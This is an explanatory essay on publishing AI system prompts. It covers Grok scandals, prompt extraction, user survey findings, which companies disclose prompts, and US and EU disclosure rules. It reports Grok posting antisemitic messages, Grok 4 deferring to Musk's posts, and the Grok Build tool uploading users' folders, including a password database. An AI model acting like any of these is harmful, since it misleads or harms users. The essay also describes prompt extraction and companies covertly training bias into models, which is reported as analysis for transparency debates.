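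Published prompts can also mislead people when the company isn't lying. In xAI's next scandal, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison guessed from the published prompt that the cause was a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed other wording, including a line that had never appeared in the published prompts, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The public record had apparently led Willison to the wrong explanation. xAI updated the files by hand, so it may not have meant to deceive anyone. Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically, which would do more to prevent this kind of failure than a law against lying.

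Even an incomplete record lets outsiders follow some changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces a week of edits to Grok's published prompt. On 9 July xAI deleted the line Willison had suspected, and on 12 July it added a similar one. The paper also reports that within months Claude's prompts went from allowing some fiction with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic sexual or violent writing. Without a public prompt, users might notice that Claude had become stricter but could not tell whether Anthropic had told it to.

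### Bias that isn't in the prompt

On 15 July xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Grok 4 had sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, was that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. If so, nobody could have discovered this behaviour by reading the earlier prompt.

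The AI Futures Project concedes that a company could also deliberately train a bias into its model. Developers typically write the values they want in a model specification, turn it into thousands of sample questions and answers, and train the model on them. A patient company could add a bias at this stage, subtler than the one in Grok's remarks about South Africa, and still publish an honest system prompt. Publishing all the training material would be impractical, so the group asks companies to publish the specification as well as the prompt.

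That would help, but a public specification can be as misleading as a public prompt if the training examples don't follow it. Whistleblowers matter more here because outsiders have little other evidence, although extraction has reached training documents as well as system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, describes how Weiss extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character from Claude 4.5 Opus in 2025. Anthropic had used the document in training and confirmed that it was genuine.

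Public prompts therefore protect well against hasty or clumsy interference but poorly against a careful plan. That protection still seems worthwhile, since the known Grok incidents were all clumsy.

### Usefulness

People who use these products every day often want to see the prompts because they explain what a product does and show its limits. For example, the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the president of the United States. Willison explains that Claude would otherwise deny it, because its training data ended too early. Anthropic dropped the line from the Opus 4.7 prompt because the new model's knowledge ran to January 2026.

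Sometimes the prompt is almost the whole product. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said that custom instructions written with teachers powered the feature. Willison asked ChatGPT for the text in several ways and got the same answer each time, which suggests that it was accurate. The instructions told ChatGPT to find out the student's level, give hints instead of answers and never do the homework. A teacher deciding whether to recommend study mode could learn more from these instructions than from most announcements.

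Developers have a stronger claim, because hidden instructions can affect software they are responsible for. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 received the current date through OpenAI's API even when he had not supplied it. Another user extracted an apparent hidden prompt that also set how wordy answers should be, on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text but wrote that he would be much more comfortable with such a prompt if he knew what was in it. The Future of Life Institute argues that outside experts who don't know the prompt have trouble checking a company's safety claims or repeating its results.

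Good documentation could provide much of the same information without publishing the prompt, but companies don't reliably write it. In 2025 Anthropic released two major features for the Claude apps with only short announcements on Twitter, and Willison had to work out for himself what they did. A company already has its prompt, however, and if it publishes the copy in use, the text can't lag behind the product.

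### Security and trade secrets

Most developers keep their system prompts confidential. Neumann and colleagues cite a Microsoft workshop that recommends telling a model to "respectfully decline" requests for its prompt, and they describe several legitimate reasons for confidentiality. Someone who knows the exact safety instructions may find it easier to get around them or to write text that hijacks the model. Competitors could also copy methods that took a company months to develop.

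The usual reply is that determined people get the prompts anyway. On 2 July 2025, the most popular public collection of extracted prompts on GitHub had nearly 66,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, and Pliny's collection had more than 7,000. Keeping a prompt secret therefore does little to hinder attackers, but it hides the prompt from ordinary users who would never try to extract it.

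This reply is persuasive but incomplete. GPT-5 strongly resisted attempts to extract its hidden prompt, and an extracted copy may have gaps or invented passages, as the 2024 copies of Claude's prompt showed. Secrecy does make an attacker's work somewhat harder, but a safeguard that fails once people read it is weak, and attackers can test a model's limits without seeing its instructions.

Some text would be dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project imagines a specification that tells a model not to mention an obscure paper on making nuclear bombs cheaply. Publishing that instruction would lead readers to the paper. The group would let companies redact such passages, provided they say what kind of material is missing and have independent experts confirm that nothing else is hidden there. With a system prompt, it is simpler to leave the secret out, since a user may well get the model to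 repeat it.

The trade-secret argument has some merit. If a company can create a feature such as study mode mostly by writing instructions, those instructions have commercial value, and LobeChat used Anthropic's instructions to build its own version of Artifacts. But LobeChat got them from the leak, so keeping them unpublished had not protected Anthropic.

Companies also publish prompts for some products and withhold them for others. OpenAI doesn't publish the ChatGPT prompt, but anyone can read the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, including one not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Mistral, a French AI company, released the code of its Vibe coding tool, including the prompts in separate, readable files. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts but not Claude Code's. If prompts were generally valuable secrets, OpenAI and Mistral would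 be unlikely to publish them in a market as competitive as coding tools.

xAI is a better-known but less certain example of uneven openness. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, available on xAI's $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt and answered yes when asked whether it had instructions to refuse. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had earlier written that "we do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault, because the page seemed to have trouble with tags in the prompt. Another user got some text out by asking for underscores in place of angle brackets. njpearman had very similar trouble with the antThinking tag, which is a reason not to assume that xAI was hiding anything. The text that user obtained may also have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could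 have found by searching the web.

xAI went further with its coding tool a year later. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that it released the entire code of Grok Build in July 2026, a day after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders to xAI's storage. One user said that it had taken his password database. As with the Grok prompts in 2025, xAI became more open only after a scandal.

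### What users say they want

Neumann and colleagues produced some of the little evidence on users' opinions. They collected 1,309 system prompts, some released by companies and many more from public collections, and sorted their contents into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its style and its safety rules. They then showed examples to 109 people and asked them about benefits, risks, transparency and control.

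In all, 89% of participants wanted some transparency about system prompts, but only 27% wanted the full text, while 23% preferred a summary. Participants most often wanted to see the information when first using a product (60%), after an update (55%) and in the settings (55%). Most also accepted that making prompts public has risks, with 73% considering security a valid concern, 57% misuse and 40% political weaponization.

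Participants also divided 100 points among ten possible risks of system prompts. They gave the most to biased worldviews, an average of 16.4 points. One person feared that companies "may try to manipulate the AI" for their own benefit, a worry close to the AI Futures Project's. Most participants (79%) liked the idea of having some control over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely.

The sample was small, and 44% of participants used AI at least daily. Participants had also just read an explanation of system prompts, and they gave up nothing by supporting transparency. The survey shows that people like the idea of openness, but it doesn't show that many of them would read a 20,000-character prompt. The demand for summaries is probably the more practical finding, and a company could publish a summary along with the full text for the few who want to check it.

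### Which companies publish

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute assessed eight AI companies and gave only Anthropic and xAI any credit for openness about their main models' system prompts. Its July 2026 assessment also included Mistral, and again credited only Anthropic and xAI.

| Company | System prompts public | Model specification public | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for the chat apps | Yes | Signed |
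| OpenAI | No | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Signed |
| xAI | Yes, last updated December 2025 | No | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | No | Promised | Declined |
| Mistral | No | No | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No public position |

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. Strictly speaking, that overlooks xAI, whose prompts were still on GitHub but were months old. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so xAI may have updated them since. If it has not, its December prompts are well out of date, because Grok 4.6 was available by August, according to xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*. xAI promised regular updates after a scandal and then let them lapse, so it deserves much less credit than Anthropic, which still keeps its log.

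### Telling a regulator instead

A company can also show its prompt to a government without making it public. This largely answers the security and trade-secret objections, but users still can't read the prompt.

In the United States, the rules cover only what federal agencies buy. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires the language models they buy to be truthful and politically neutral. According to the text in the Federal Register, vendors can be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing either the system prompt or other documents, such as specifications or evaluations.

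The White House budget director set out the details that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things, including a usage policy and a way to report biased answers. An agency that decides it needs more information can use a second list, which includes the system prompt. The vendor gives the prompt to the agency. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the memo.

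Measure 7.1 in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies can remove commercially sensitive details. As signatories, OpenAI and Google have agreed to show European officials text that they don't publish for their users. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

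The Code calls for "the system prompt" in the singular, but a model can have different prompts in different products. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that signatories should supply the prompts for all their own products that use the model, including apps and APIs. He notes that Grok 4's chat prompt had a rule about political questions that its API prompt lacked, so officials who saw only one would misjudge the safeguards. This reading makes sense, but it is Chan's interpretation, and the AI Office might accept less.

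Timing is another weakness. Companies must update the report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and usually every six months for their most capable models. A small edit to the prompt doesn't necessarily trigger an update, so a change like the one to Grok in May 2025 might not reach the AI Office for months, even though users noticed its effects quickly.

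Chan argues that the prompts officials receive must match those in use. He suggests that the AI Office check this by comparing them with copies that outsiders have extracted. He links to Pliny's collection but cautions that such copies can be unreliable.
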